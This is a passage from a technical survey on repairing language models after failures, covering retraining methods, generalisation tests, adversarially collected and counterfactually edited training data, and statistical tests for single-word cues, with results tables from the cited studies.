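The data also helped ALBERT, a newer model than RoBERTa that no worker had tried to fool. ALBERT scored 69.1% on the expert test before this training, 83.1% after training with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data. It made 16% fewer errors with the updated-model data than with the ordinary data. The reduction for RoBERTa was 26%, so part of the original advantage was specific to the type of model the workers had tried to fool.

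None of the three arms did better than the starting model on two outside test sets, HANS and a part of MultiNLI drawn from unfamiliar kinds of text. Each passage had about 700 training examples, enough to cover much of what one could ask about it. The twenty rounds made RoBERTa better at judging statements about those ten passages, but there is no sign that they improved its inference in general.

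### Retraining only a few weights

Changing fewer weights does not reliably limit the damage. The most popular method of this kind is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. When Marek and colleagues taught mathematics to a model with 205 million parameters, the model learned less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and forgot more.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, instead search for the particular weights involved in a failure. They look in the MLP layers, which hold much of a language model's weights. Each row of weights in such a layer produces one number, and the method looks for rows that do harm:

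1. Run the model on training questions and separate the wrong answers from the right ones. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrects each wrong answer while changing as little of the reasoning as possible.
2. Search for rows that can be switched off so that the corrected answers become more likely and the right answers stay likely.
3. Refine the choice by letting the model answer freely with those rows off, four times per question, and rewarding correct answers and sound reasoning.
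4. Switch rows back on if the repair works without turning them off.
5. Fine-tune only the remaining rows on the corrected answers.

The researchers applied this to a mixed set of GSM8K failures in two 8-billion-parameter models. The search selected 1.49% of the MLP rows in Qwen3-8B and 1.40% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table compares the results with LoRA's, in percent. The eight other tests cover common sense, science, truthfulness, statistics and mathematics.

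| Model | Test | Before | LoRA | RESCUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 80 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3-8B | Average of eight other tests | 66.6 | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 73 | 50 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average of eight other tests | 62.4 | 56.6 | 61.3 |

For Qwen, LoRA also did no damage on average, so the advantage of RESCUE is three points on GSM8K in a single training run. The gap is much wider for Llama, but LoRA lost 23 points there on the task it was being trained on, which suggests unsuitable training settings more than a general flaw in LoRA. About three-quarters of LoRA's loss on the other tests came from multi-step arithmetic, which fell from 73% to 38%. RESCUE used examples that the model already got right when choosing its rows, whereas the LoRA run had no such protection. A comparison with LoRA plus replay would show whether the search for rows is worthwhile.

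Llama's accuracy on the paper's repair sets rose from 6% to 75.5%. Three-quarters of each mixed repair set was training data, so these scores partly measure memorization and can be misleading. In a second experiment, on medical exam questions, accuracy on the repair sets rose from 3% to 78.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 81% for Llama. But on MedMCQA, the general benchmark that the questions came from, Qwen went from 59% to 60% and Llama stayed at 59%.

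Narrow repairs also worked less well on reworded problems. The researchers made sets of 100 variants of a single failure, such as losing track of a changing quantity, and found the harmful rows for each set. Switching off those rows raised Qwen's average accuracy on five such sets to 89%, but on reworded versions of the same problems, accuracy rose only from 10% to 25%. Llama reached 94% on the original wording and 75% on the new wording.

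RESCUE can also run in several rounds. After five repairs in a row, the models had lost at most 8 points on any failure fixed earlier. Qwen's average on the eight other tests fell by only 0.4 points and Llama's by 2.0, but Llama's score on the harder MATH-500 problems dropped from 48% to 42%. Qwen's overall GSM8K score was 80% both before and after the repairs, even though they almost completely fixed five kinds of failure.

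### Training on the weakest areas

A developer can also use failures to decide which new examples to make, without training on the failures themselves. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LegendBench* with questions about chart legends. Their benchmark separately tests whether a model can read the legend, match each entry to the right line or bar, read off values, and reason about them. Qwen3-8B was fairly good at reading legends but weak at matching entries and reading off values.

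The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of the model with the same training budget. They trained one on random examples from the benchmark's generator and the other mainly on examples from the two weak areas. The table shows percent accuracy on new examples and, as an outside check, on ChartQA, an older chart test.

| | Before | Random examples | Weakest areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.0 | 64.5 | 67.7 |
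| Every step for a chart question right | 14.2 | 21.7 | 24.6 |
| Reading the legend | 75.5 | 80.3 | 83.6 |
| Matching entries to marks | 52.9 | 61.5 | 69.0 |
| Extracting values | 43.6 | 49.0 | 50.7 |
| Reasoning | 47.1 | 55.1 | 52.1 |
| ChartQA | 83.8 | 82.7 | 84.3 |

Training on random examples gave about two-thirds of the overall gain. Targeting helped most with matching and added little for extracting values, although that was the weakest area. It also improved reasoning less than random examples did, because more of the training went to other areas. On ChartQA, the gain over the untrained model was half a point, with no error bars. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the improvement carries over to other charts, but the safer conclusion is that targeted training did no harm there.

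### Choosing text from the pretraining data

Sometimes fine-tuning on questions and answers doesn't fix a weakness because the base model lacks a skill that the later training relies on. In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) try to teach the missing skill earlier. They train a model by reinforcement learning and look for phrases that often appear in its failed attempts. For the small model OLMo2-1B, only 5.6% of attempts containing "Let's recheck" ended in a correct answer.

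They then collect 35 million tokens of passages containing such phrases from public pretraining data. They train the base model on this text, then repeat the same reinforcement learning. As a control, they train another model on the same amount of text found with neutral phrases such as "step 1". The table shows some of the final scores, in percent.

| Test | Model | No extra text | Neutral text | Text chosen from failures |
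|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OLMo2-1B, text added before the last stage of pretraining | 37.4 | 36.2 | 38.2 |
| GSM8K | OLMo2-1B, finished base model | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | 74.5 | 73.0 | 75.4 |
| Four mixed tasks | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 72.1 | 74.0 |
| Four mixed tasks | OLMo2-1B, finished base model | 52.6 | 49.5 | 51.5 |

The chosen text beat the neutral text in 10 of 11 settings. If the choice of text made no difference and the settings were independent, this would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time, but the settings share models and text. Each individual gain is uncertain, because repeated runs of OLMo2-1B on GSM8K had a standard deviation of about one point and most of the Qwen results come from a single run. In the first row, which averages three runs, the 2.0-point lead over neutral text is about two standard deviations, while the 0.8-point gain over no extra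 text is within the variation between runs. In the last row, the model would have done better with no extra training.

The method worked better for missing skills than for bad habits. Before the repair, Qwen3-4B failed all 56 attempts containing "the inverse of A", and afterwards it got about half of them right. OLMo2-1B wrote "Let's recheck" nearly four times as often after the repair, but its success rate in those attempts rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%. For the finished OLMo2-1B, training on a curated collection of mathematical web pages worked as well on GSM8K as training on the text chosen from failures, so a developer who already has good data on the subject may not need the search.

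Training on too much text lowered Qwen3-4B's scores. Before any reinforcement learning, the model averaged 37.5% on eight mathematics and science tests. Training on 35 million tokens of chosen text raised this to 40.5%, but 100 million tokens lowered it to 35.2% and a billion to 18.8%. Mixing in random documents did not prevent the loss, which seems to contradict the results on replay. A likely explanation is that these documents were also new text for Qwen to learn, because its own training data is secret and they came from OLMo's instead. Substitute data similarly increased Llama's forgetting in the Verilog experiment.

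### A worked repair plan

Suppose a developer has an open model with 8 billion parameters and 600 confirmed failures on word problems that contain an irrelevant clause. The quantities below are reasonable starting points based on these experiments, but no study has shown them to be the best.

1. **Split the failures.** Use 300 for training, 100 for development and 200 for the final test. Keep all versions of a problem together.
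2. **Build the mixture.** To the 300 training failures, add 300 similar problems that the model already solves. Include some in which the extra clause does affect the answer, or the model may learn to ignore every extra clause. Then add 600 ordinary examples, so that replay makes up half of the mixture. Take them from the model's original training data if it is public, and otherwise have the unmodified model generate them.
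3. **Vary the dose.** Train separate copies on 75, 150 and 300 failures, scaling the rest of the mixture in proportion, with three random seeds for each dose. Train a control on 1,200 ordinary examples and no failures. If the score is still rising between 150 and 300, collect more failures.
4. **Vary the replay.** If the largest dose damages other skills, raise the ordinary examples from 600 to 2,400, which makes replay 80% of the mixture. If it does no damage but the repair is weak, try 150, or 20%.
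5. **Stop in time.** Score the model four times in each pass through the data. Stop after four checks without improvement on the development failures, or as soon as accuracy on 2,000 ordinary development questions falls by more than one point. Keep the version with the best score on the development failures among those that stayed within the limit.

The one-point limit makes sense only if the test is large enough. If 100 of the 2,000 answers change between right and wrong, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about √100 / 2,000, or 0.5 points, so a one-point fall is twice the standard error. Accuracy on the 100 development failures is much less precise, with a standard error of about 5 points at 60% accuracy. When two versions score within that margin on the failures, the one with less training is the safer choice.

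The developer should run the original model again on the test failures before training. It will probably get some of them right by chance, and the repair should not get credit for those. These are the scores to record before and after:

| Score | What to look for afterwards |
|---|---|
| 200 test failures, five tries each | A clear rise over both the original model and the control |
| Similar problems the original model solved, kept out of training | No fall |
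| Ordinary test of the same task | No fall, and ideally a rise |
| Several unrelated tests, each listed separately | No large fall hidden by the average |
| Number of ordinary answers that went from right to wrong | About as many as in the control |
| Spread between the three seeds | Much smaller than the gain |

If the repair passes, the developer can collect new failures from the repaired model and start a second round. This round should retrain the original model on the failures from both rounds, so that the model doesn't forget the first repair while learning the second. The developer can stop when a new round improves the score on the task's ordinary test by less than the score varies between training runs with different random seeds.

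## Testing whether a repair holds on other data

A retrained model may have learned only a pattern in how the developer made the training examples, so the developer has to test it on examples made in other ways.

### Five tests, from near to far

Suppose an NLI model treats shared words as a sign of entailment. Its developer retrains it on passive sentences, such as the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". The table lists five tests of the repair, each further from the training examples than the one above it.

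| Test | Example | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| New items from the same template | "The senator was helped by the judge", "The senator helped the judge" | The model has not just memorised the training sentences |
| New templates | "The actor who the doctor paid slept", "The actor paid the doctor" | It has learned more than one sentence pattern |
| The same weakness, probed by another method | People try to fool the live model with shared words, or experts edit real sentences | The weakness itself has shrunk |
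| Other weaknesses | Tests of negation, numbers and spelling | The repair did no harm elsewhere, and a rise suggests that it taught something general |
| The original task | The original test set, plus ordinary examples from other sources | The repair did not cost ordinary performance, and a rise shows that it helps there |

A repair can be worth having even if it doesn't improve scores on tests of other weaknesses, because only a drop in those scores counts against it. New templates can differ from the old ones in several ways. In the number test described earlier, BERT handled new templates but failed on new ranges of numbers.

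### Leaving some test types out of training

A developer with a large test suite can measure how well a repair generalises by training a model on part of the suite and testing it on the rest. Luz de Araujo and Roth did this twice, first with *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite for programs that detect hate speech. Its 3,728 short examples cover 29 functions, each a narrow behaviour such as recognising that "No [group] deserves to die" is not hateful. Related functions are grouped into 11 classes, and the function in this example belongs to the negation class. The examples mention seven groups of people, including women, Muslims and immigrants.

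Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, trained BERT on labelled tweets and then on HateCheck examples. They repeated the second step many times, each time leaving out one function, one group of people or one whole class of functions. Accuracy rose significantly on the left-out functions and groups. It rose more for groups, probably because HateCheck fills the same templates with different group names, so the model had already seen the templates used for the left-out group. Accuracy did not change significantly on the left-out classes, and the F1 score on ordinary tweets fell significantly.

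Individual tweets show how the damage arose. HateCheck includes hateful sentences with spaces between the letters, to catch attempts to evade filters, but no harmless sentences written that way. One person had tweeted a request for a scholarship with the letters spaced out. The model gave this tweet a 98% chance of being harmless before the HateCheck training and 1% afterwards. The training also helped the model recognise an abusive tweet about men, a group HateCheck does not cover. The researchers picked these tweets from those with the largest changes, so they don't show how often such changes happen.

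In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) extended the method to the CheckList suites for three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and answering questions about SQuAD passages. They left out single functions, whole classes, or one of CheckList's three types of test. To summarise each result, they combined the pass rate on the suite (s) with the score on the ordinary test set (t) in a harmonic mean:

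G = 2st / (s + t).

The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, so a model cannot get a high G by passing the suite while failing the task. The table gives results for BERT with standard training. "Suite" means CheckList examples, and "both" means a mixture of CheckList and ordinary examples.

| Task | Training | Ordinary test | G, trained functions | G, new functions | G, new classes | G, new test types |
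|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Ordinary data only | 91.7 | – | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Sentiment | then suite | 82.3 | 90.3 | 86.6 | 81.0 | 66.0 |
| Sentiment | then both | 90.8 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 71.9 |
| Question pairs | Ordinary data only | 91.3 | – | 74.7 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| Question pairs | then suite | 89.4 | 93.3 | 80.1 | 75.8 | 73.7 |
| Question pairs | then both | 91.8 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
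| SQuAD | Ordinary data only | 84.6 | – | 67.6 | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| SQuAD | then suite | 3.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| SQuAD | then both | 83.4 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

The mixture improved all three models by about 20 points on trained functions. On new classes, it gained 7 points for sentiment and 1 for question pairs, and the SQuAD model did worse than before. A developer who looked only at trained functions would therefore overestimate the improvement. The researchers tried 24 combinations of training data and method on each task, including several designed to improve generalisation, but none significantly improved the SQuAD score on new classes.

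The collapse to 3.8% on SQuAD came from a flaw in the suite's invariance tests, which check only that the answer stays the same after a harmless edit. A model can therefore pass them by giving the same useless answer every time. Some retrained models marked the first word, a full stop or nothing at all as the answer, both on the invariance tests and on ordinary questions. They still answered nearly all of the simple template questions correctly, so their suite scores were excellent. Adding ordinary examples to the training data removed most of the damage, because useless answers to those examples are wrong.

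Training on one function can also make a similar one worse. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not mean the same as "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" A model trained on only one of these patterns can learn to give every pair with swapped names the same label. It then fails almost completely on the other pattern, doing worse than if it had trained on neither. A repair set therefore needs examples that look like the failures but have a different correct answer.

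### A randomised study of adversarial questions

Comparisons of adversarial and ordinary training data often use datasets that different people wrote from different passages, so the model in the loop is only one possible cause of any difference. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a newer model, ELECTRA, and the third saw no model. The writers worked from 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article.

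Every writer received $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage. Writers who worked against a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers threw out all of a writer's work if at least 20% of the checked questions were invalid. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced some 50,000 questions per group.

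A question that fooled BERT differs from an ordinary question in two ways: the writer was trying to fool a model, and the attempt worked. To separate the two effects, the researchers built three training sets. The "fooled" set contained the questions that had fooled BERT. For each passage, the "random" set contained the same number of questions, drawn from all five that the BERT group wrote, whether or not they had fooled the model. The "ordinary" set also matched that number, but drew from the five questions that the group without a model wrote about the passage. Each set therefore had 11,330 training questions, spread over the passages in the same way.

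The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times each on every set. They tested the resulting models on the three sets of adversarial questions from Beat the AI and on 12 outside datasets, on subjects including news, trivia, biomedicine and school textbooks. The table gives average exact match.

| Model | Tests | Fooled | Random | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 3 adversarial sets | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
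| RoBERTa | 12 outside datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| BERT | 3 adversarial sets | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| BERT | 12 outside datasets | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| ELECTRA | 3 adversarial sets | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| ELECTRA | 12 outside datasets | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

Training on questions that had fooled BERT helped RoBERTa a lot with other adversarial questions. Compared with training on ordinary questions, it raised RoBERTa's score by 9.1 points on the Beat the AI questions written against RoBERTa, 6.3 on those written against BiDAF and 10.2 on those written against BERT (the paper's text gives 9.3). BiDAF and BERT gained little or nothing on average, and BERT lost 5 points on the questions written against BiDAF. Their scores also varied much more between training runs than RoBERTa's did.

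On the outside datasets, training on questions that had fooled a model gave worse results than training on ordinary questions in 34 of 36 comparisons. Both exceptions were on DROP, a reading test that needs arithmetic, where RoBERTa scored 34.1 after training on the questions that had fooled a model and 24.4 after training on the ordinary ones. DROP's writers also had to write questions that a model got wrong, so this is another case of training on adversarial data helping with an adversarial test.

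Most of the loss came from keeping only the successful questions. On the outside datasets, models trained on the random set scored only 1 to 3 points lower than models trained on the ordinary set, while those trained on the fooled set scored 6 to 10 points lower. The random set also did at least as well as the fooled set on the adversarial tests. Its advantage is striking because the two sets overlap a good deal. The 11,330 fooled questions came from 3,412 passages with five questions each, an average of about 3.3 per passage, so about two-thirds of the random set had probably fooled BERT too.

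Writers adapted to the model they were trying to fool, which narrowed what models trained on their questions could learn. In development sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random ones and 50 of the fooled ones. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers asked for them less often, and keeping only the questions that fooled it then removed about half of the date questions that remained. Invalid questions may also have hurt the trained models, because the researchers checked only a sample, and a question with a wrong reference answer is more likely to look like a model failure.

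The researchers also tested adding new questions to the original training data of a model that had already learned the task, which is a more relevant comparison for a repair. The table shows average exact match for RoBERTa, whose original training set had 23,100 questions.

| Added to the original questions | 3 adversarial sets | 12 outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| 11,330 fooled questions | 36.9 | 42.2 |
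| 11,330 random adversarial questions | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| 11,330 ordinary questions | 28.7 | 47.7 |

Adding only the failures raised the adversarial score by 10 points and lowered the outside score by 4, even though two-thirds of the training data was ordinary. On the original development set, RoBERTa's score fell only from 73.5 to 72.6, so a developer who checked only that set would have missed most of the loss. Adding the random adversarial questions gave the same gain without the loss. A project that collects examples with a model in the loop should therefore keep valid examples that did not fool the model, as the twenty-round study of natural language inference did. Even in that study, the repaired models did no better than the starting model on outside tests.

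### Counterfactually augmented data

Researchers have also tried to design training examples that a model cannot solve with a shortcut. For counterfactually augmented data, people take an existing example and change as little as possible to make a different label correct. The method resembles contrast sets, but developers use the edited examples for training. If a worker rewrites a negative review of a horror film as a positive one, the word "horror" appears once with each label, so a model can no longer use it to guess the sentiment.

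Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) argued for this approach in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. Workers rewrote about 2,400 film reviews to reverse their sentiment. In one review, a worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and the rating from 3 out of 10 to 8 out of 10. Other workers edited SNLI pairs, changing either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels. Workers took about five minutes per review and four per SNLI sentence, and the project cost $10,778.

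For sentiment, the researchers trained one BERT model on 3,400 reviews, half of them edited, and another on 3,400 ordinary reviews. The first model scored 95.1% on the edited test reviews, compared with 86.1% for the second, but 88.5% on the original ones, compared with 90.2%. It also did better on Amazon and Yelp reviews and on Twitter messages. For natural language inference, accuracy on edited pairs rose from 55.4% to 67.1%, but the researchers tested only on original and edited SNLI pairs. Of the five tests, the sentiment repair passed the one on ordinary data from other sources, while the inference repair had passed only the one on new examples of the kind it trained on.

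Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran the missing test in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on 8,300 SNLI pairs from the edited dataset and on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, then tested both models on MultiNLI, which has more kinds of text. The edited data gave no advantage over the ordinary data, though it gave better results than the 1,700 original pairs that workers had edited. On the negation stress test described earlier, the model trained with the edits did worse than the one trained on those 1,700 pairs alone. Edited examples also repeat most of their source text, and the edited dataset had fewer different four-word sequences than the ordinary one (42,500 compared with 60,200).

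Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why the edits sometimes fail. Suppose the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something", and a worker changes "eating" to "drinking" to change the label. The rest of the sentence now appears with both labels, so the model learns to look only at the verb. That protects it against accidental clues, but it also teaches the model to ignore relevant words that nobody edited. Here it learns to ignore "two", which would matter if another hypothesis said "three".

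They tested this by sorting the SNLI edits into types, such as inserting words, replacing single words and changing a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 pairs and their 700 edits of one type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. Training on insertions raised accuracy on new insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it from 69.3% to 55.0% on negation changes and from 75.2% to 67.8% on single-word replacements. Edits that replaced whole phrases transferred best, probably because they cover many smaller kinds of change.

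The edits also strengthened two old shortcuts. Workers often used a negation to create a contradiction, so words like "not" were linked to contradiction even more closely in the edited data than in the original SNLI pairs. The link between shared words and entailment also grew stronger.

The table shows results for and against the method. Each row gives accuracy in percent for equal numbers of training examples.

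| Test | Model | Ordinary data | With edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Amazon reviews | BERT | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Sentiment, Twitter | BERT | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Sentiment, Yelp reviews | BERT | 85.3 | 89.4 |
| Inference, MultiNLI | BERT | 59.7 | 60.2 |
| Inference, MultiNLI | RoBERTa | 73.8 | 70.0 |
| Inference, negation stress test | RoBERTa | 57.5 | 49.6 |

The two sides mostly measured different things, and Joshi and He found three conditions that explain much of the disagreement. The variety of edits matters most to a developer because it is the easiest to control. With the number of examples fixed at 1,400, accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the edits covered more types. The amount of data also matters, since edits beat ordinary SNLI pairs only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, the ordinary pairs kept adding new material while the edits repeated familiar changes. Finally, a model with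 more pretraining has less to gain from the edits, as the two MultiNLI rows suggest.

The task probably matters as well. A film review is long, and reversing its sentiment usually takes several different changes, so even a small set of edited reviews contains a lot of variety. An SNLI sentence often needs only one new word. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), which describes a program that rewrites film reviews more freely than minimal editing allows, fits this explanation. On most outside sentiment tests, training on the program's reviews gave better results than training on the crowdworkers' edits. The crowdworkers' edits still worked better for tests that people had made by editing.

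Neither critique rejects edited examples for testing. Huang and colleagues recommend them for that purpose and object only to buying them as training data. Their objection assumes that editing an example takes a worker about as long as writing a new one.

### Measuring single-word cues

A developer can look for new shortcuts before retraining by checking whether any single word in the repair data predicts the label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) developed a statistical test for this in *Competency Problems*. They make the strict assumption that no single word should carry information about the label in a test of language understanding. For example, "amazing" often appears in positive reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence.

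For each word, the test compares the share of examples with a given label (p̂) to the share expected if the word were uninformative (p₀), taking into account the number of times the word appears (n):

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

SNLI has three equally common labels, so p₀ is 1/3. Suppose 40% of the examples with a certain word are neutral. If the word appears 900 times, the numerator is 0.0667 and the denominator is 0.0157, so z is 4.2. The result depends heavily on n:

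| Occurrences | Share neutral | z |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40% | 1.3 |
| 900 | 40% | 4.2 |
| 9,000 | 40% | 13.4 |

SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and some will look suspicious by chance. Correcting for this gives a threshold of about z = 5, so only the word with 9,000 occurrences counts as a cue. Judging words by their share alone, which is 40% in all three rows, finds rare, extreme words such as "nobody" but misses common words with a slight bias. The strongest cues for "neutral" in SNLI by the z test are "for" and "to".

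Models do pick up these weaker cues. The researchers gave a model trained on SNLI a single word in place of one sentence and left the other sentence empty. The model's probability for a label was on average 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 words with the lowest. Such inputs are unnatural, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

Collecting more data from the same writers does not remove a cue. Suppose there are two labels, and a writer who thinks of a negative sentence containing "amazing" discards it with probability r and thinks of another. Among the sentences with "amazing" that survive, the share of positive ones is

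1 / (2 − r).

When r is 20%, this is 55.6% no matter how many sentences the writer produces. A larger dataset only makes the bias easier to detect and to learn. After about 2,000 occurrences of the word, z reaches 5.

The same formula would have revealed the HateCheck problem if spaced-out letters were treated as a word. About 69% of HateCheck's examples are hateful, compared with all 173 examples in the function with added spaces, which gives a z of 8.9. A few dozen harmless sentences with spaced-out letters would have weakened the cue before training. Other dataset builders already use the test. *CKBP v2* (2023), a dataset of commonsense statements, reports 83 cues among 3,852 words.

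Gardner and colleagues also derived, under some strong assumptions, that edits remove single-word cues if they change the correct label about half the time, whichever words they touch. They checked this against two of the contrast sets described earlier. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 43% of the edits that touched the median word changed the label, and almost all cues disappeared from the edited questions. In the film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many cues as the originals.

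The second result helps explain the mixed record of counterfactually augmented data, in which every edit also changes the label. When a developer combines the original and edited reviews, a word that workers leave unchanged appears equally often with both labels. But the words they remove and insert, such as "great" and "bad", still correlate with the label. Adding some edits that leave the label unchanged would bring the data closer to the half-and-half rule.

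### Why balancing cannot remove every cue

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that removing single-word cues leaves others behind. They give this training set for sentiment:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so z is zero for all of them. A model can still get every example right by memorising pairs of words. Such a model would label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it would have to guess the label when "good" appears alone.

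Balancing pairs of words as well would remove useful information. To balance "very good", the developer would need as many negative examples containing it as positive ones, and the same for the other three pairs. In this small dataset, the pairs carry all the information about the label, so a model would have nothing left to learn. Likewise, if every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the label can't be predicted from the text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some amount of balancing removes all the misleading cues and keeps the useful information.

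They also doubt that removing every cue should be the goal. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else about a story should assume so. That assumption is sometimes wrong, but a model trained on data balanced to remove it would lack common sense. They would rather teach models to handle constructions such as negation and sarcasm, and to ask for clarification or decline to answer when there is too little context.

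One reply is that partial balancing is still useful, which Schwartz and Stanovsky accept in a footnote. Training on the filtered SNLI data described earlier improved RoBERTa's scores on HANS, although the data must still have contained many cues. Removing the most common cues also leaves a model with rarer ones. A word that occurs thousands of times may occur in any particular pair only a few times, so the model has much less evidence for a shortcut based on that pair. This helps less as models get better at learning from rare patterns. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that within a year or two, models improved on two filtered datasets, from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande.

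The disagreement is partly about what makes a cue a fault. Gardner and colleagues want to test whether a model understands language, so they count any single-word cue as a flaw. They agree that the link between "amazing" and praise is useful to someone who only wants to sort film reviews. A developer repairing a model for a particular use is closer to the person sorting reviews, for whom a cue is harmful if it fails on the data the model will be used on. The developer can find this out by testing the model on outside data, but not by counting words in the training set.

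### How far repairs of newer models reach

Most of the experiments in this section used models from 2018 to 2020, so their exact gains and losses may not carry over to current chatbots. The few repairs of newer models described earlier also varied in how well they generalized. Training on mathematics problems with difficult distractions made models more robust on problems unlike those in training, so this repair passed the test on new templates. After weight-level repairs, Qwen3-8B still failed most reworded versions of the repaired problems, while Llama-3.1-8B solved most of its own. The same kind of repair can therefore hold in one model and fail in another, so developers have to repeat the tests for each model.

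A developer can also apply the hold-out method to repairs made through the prompt. *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) describes a version where the prompt contains written rules for the desired behaviour, for example that changing a person's name should not change the sentiment of a sentence. The developer removes one rule, or a class of related rules, and scores the model on the behaviour the removed rules described. If the score stays above that of a prompt with no rules, the remaining rules have helped with a case they do not mention.

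## Choosing between human-written and machine-generated examples

A developer repairing a model has to choose between paying people to write examples and generating them with a program. This choice partly determines how broadly the repair generalizes. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people and programs did the same task.

### Swapping words in the same film reviews

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave 170 IMDb film reviews to 43 online workers and four programs, including TextFooler. The workers and programs had to make the same RoBERTa model misjudge a review's sentiment by replacing single words. Workers saw the model's new prediction after every change, and colours marked the words that most affected that prediction. Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness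 of the altered reviews.

| Writer | Fooled the model (%) | Of those, kept the sentiment (%) | Did both (%) | Queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8 | 58 | 28 | 10.9 |
| BAE | 43.0 | 82 | 35 | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4 | 93 | 92 | 515 |
| Genetic | 38.2 | 86 | 33 | 3,558 |
| SememePSO | 100.0 | 82 | 82 | 140,956 |

The "did both" column is the product of the two columns before it. It is approximate because the researchers left out texts that raters scored as exactly neutral. The valid examples that fooled the model were about equally natural whether written by people or programs, and no program differed significantly from people.

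People needed far fewer queries, but that advantage is smaller than it looks because the count leaves out those used to produce the coloured hints, one for every word in the review. Queries also take little time compared with human labour. Workers spent an average of 111 minutes on four reviews, which comes to roughly 100 minutes for each valid success. A few slow workers probably raised that average, and the instructions required at least 15 versions of each review.

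Surprisingly, people kept the sentiment less often than the programs did. Changing the sentiment is the easiest way to change a sentiment model's answer, and nobody checked the workers' edits as they made them. But the programs' high scores come from a lenient test. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", which reversed the meaning of the sentence. Raters still scored the review as very negative because the rest of it was.

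In the newer *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell true personal stories from invented ones. They then asked people and Llama 3.3 to rewrite whole stories so that the classifier would change its label, with up to ten attempts each.

| Task | People succeeded (%) | Llama 3.3 succeeded (%) |
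|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story seem true | 52.7 | 90.6 |
| Make a true story seem invented | 52.2 | 4.2 |

Llama made stories sound more truthful in both tasks, for instance by using fewer words about thinking, whereas people changed their wording in opposite directions for the two tasks. Much of Llama's success did not depend on trying to fool the classifier. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase, 35.4% of the invented stories passed as true, compared with 53.8% on the first attempt when they told it the goal. A developer who used only Llama would have found one of the classifier's weaknesses and almost entirely missed the other.

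People's rewrites again strayed further from the original than Llama's did. The researchers discarded the 70 least faithful human rewrites, about a quarter, before calculating these rates. None of Llama's needed to be discarded for that reason. The experiment tested only one classifier and one fairly old open model, so other generators may have different blind spots.

### Training a generator on human attacks

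Neither experiment tested whether the examples are useful for training. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, using Adversarial NLI. That dataset has three rounds of human-written attacks, so a model can be trained on one round and tested on later ones. They started with a BERT model that had already trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and the round 1 attacks, then added machine-made examples from several sources.

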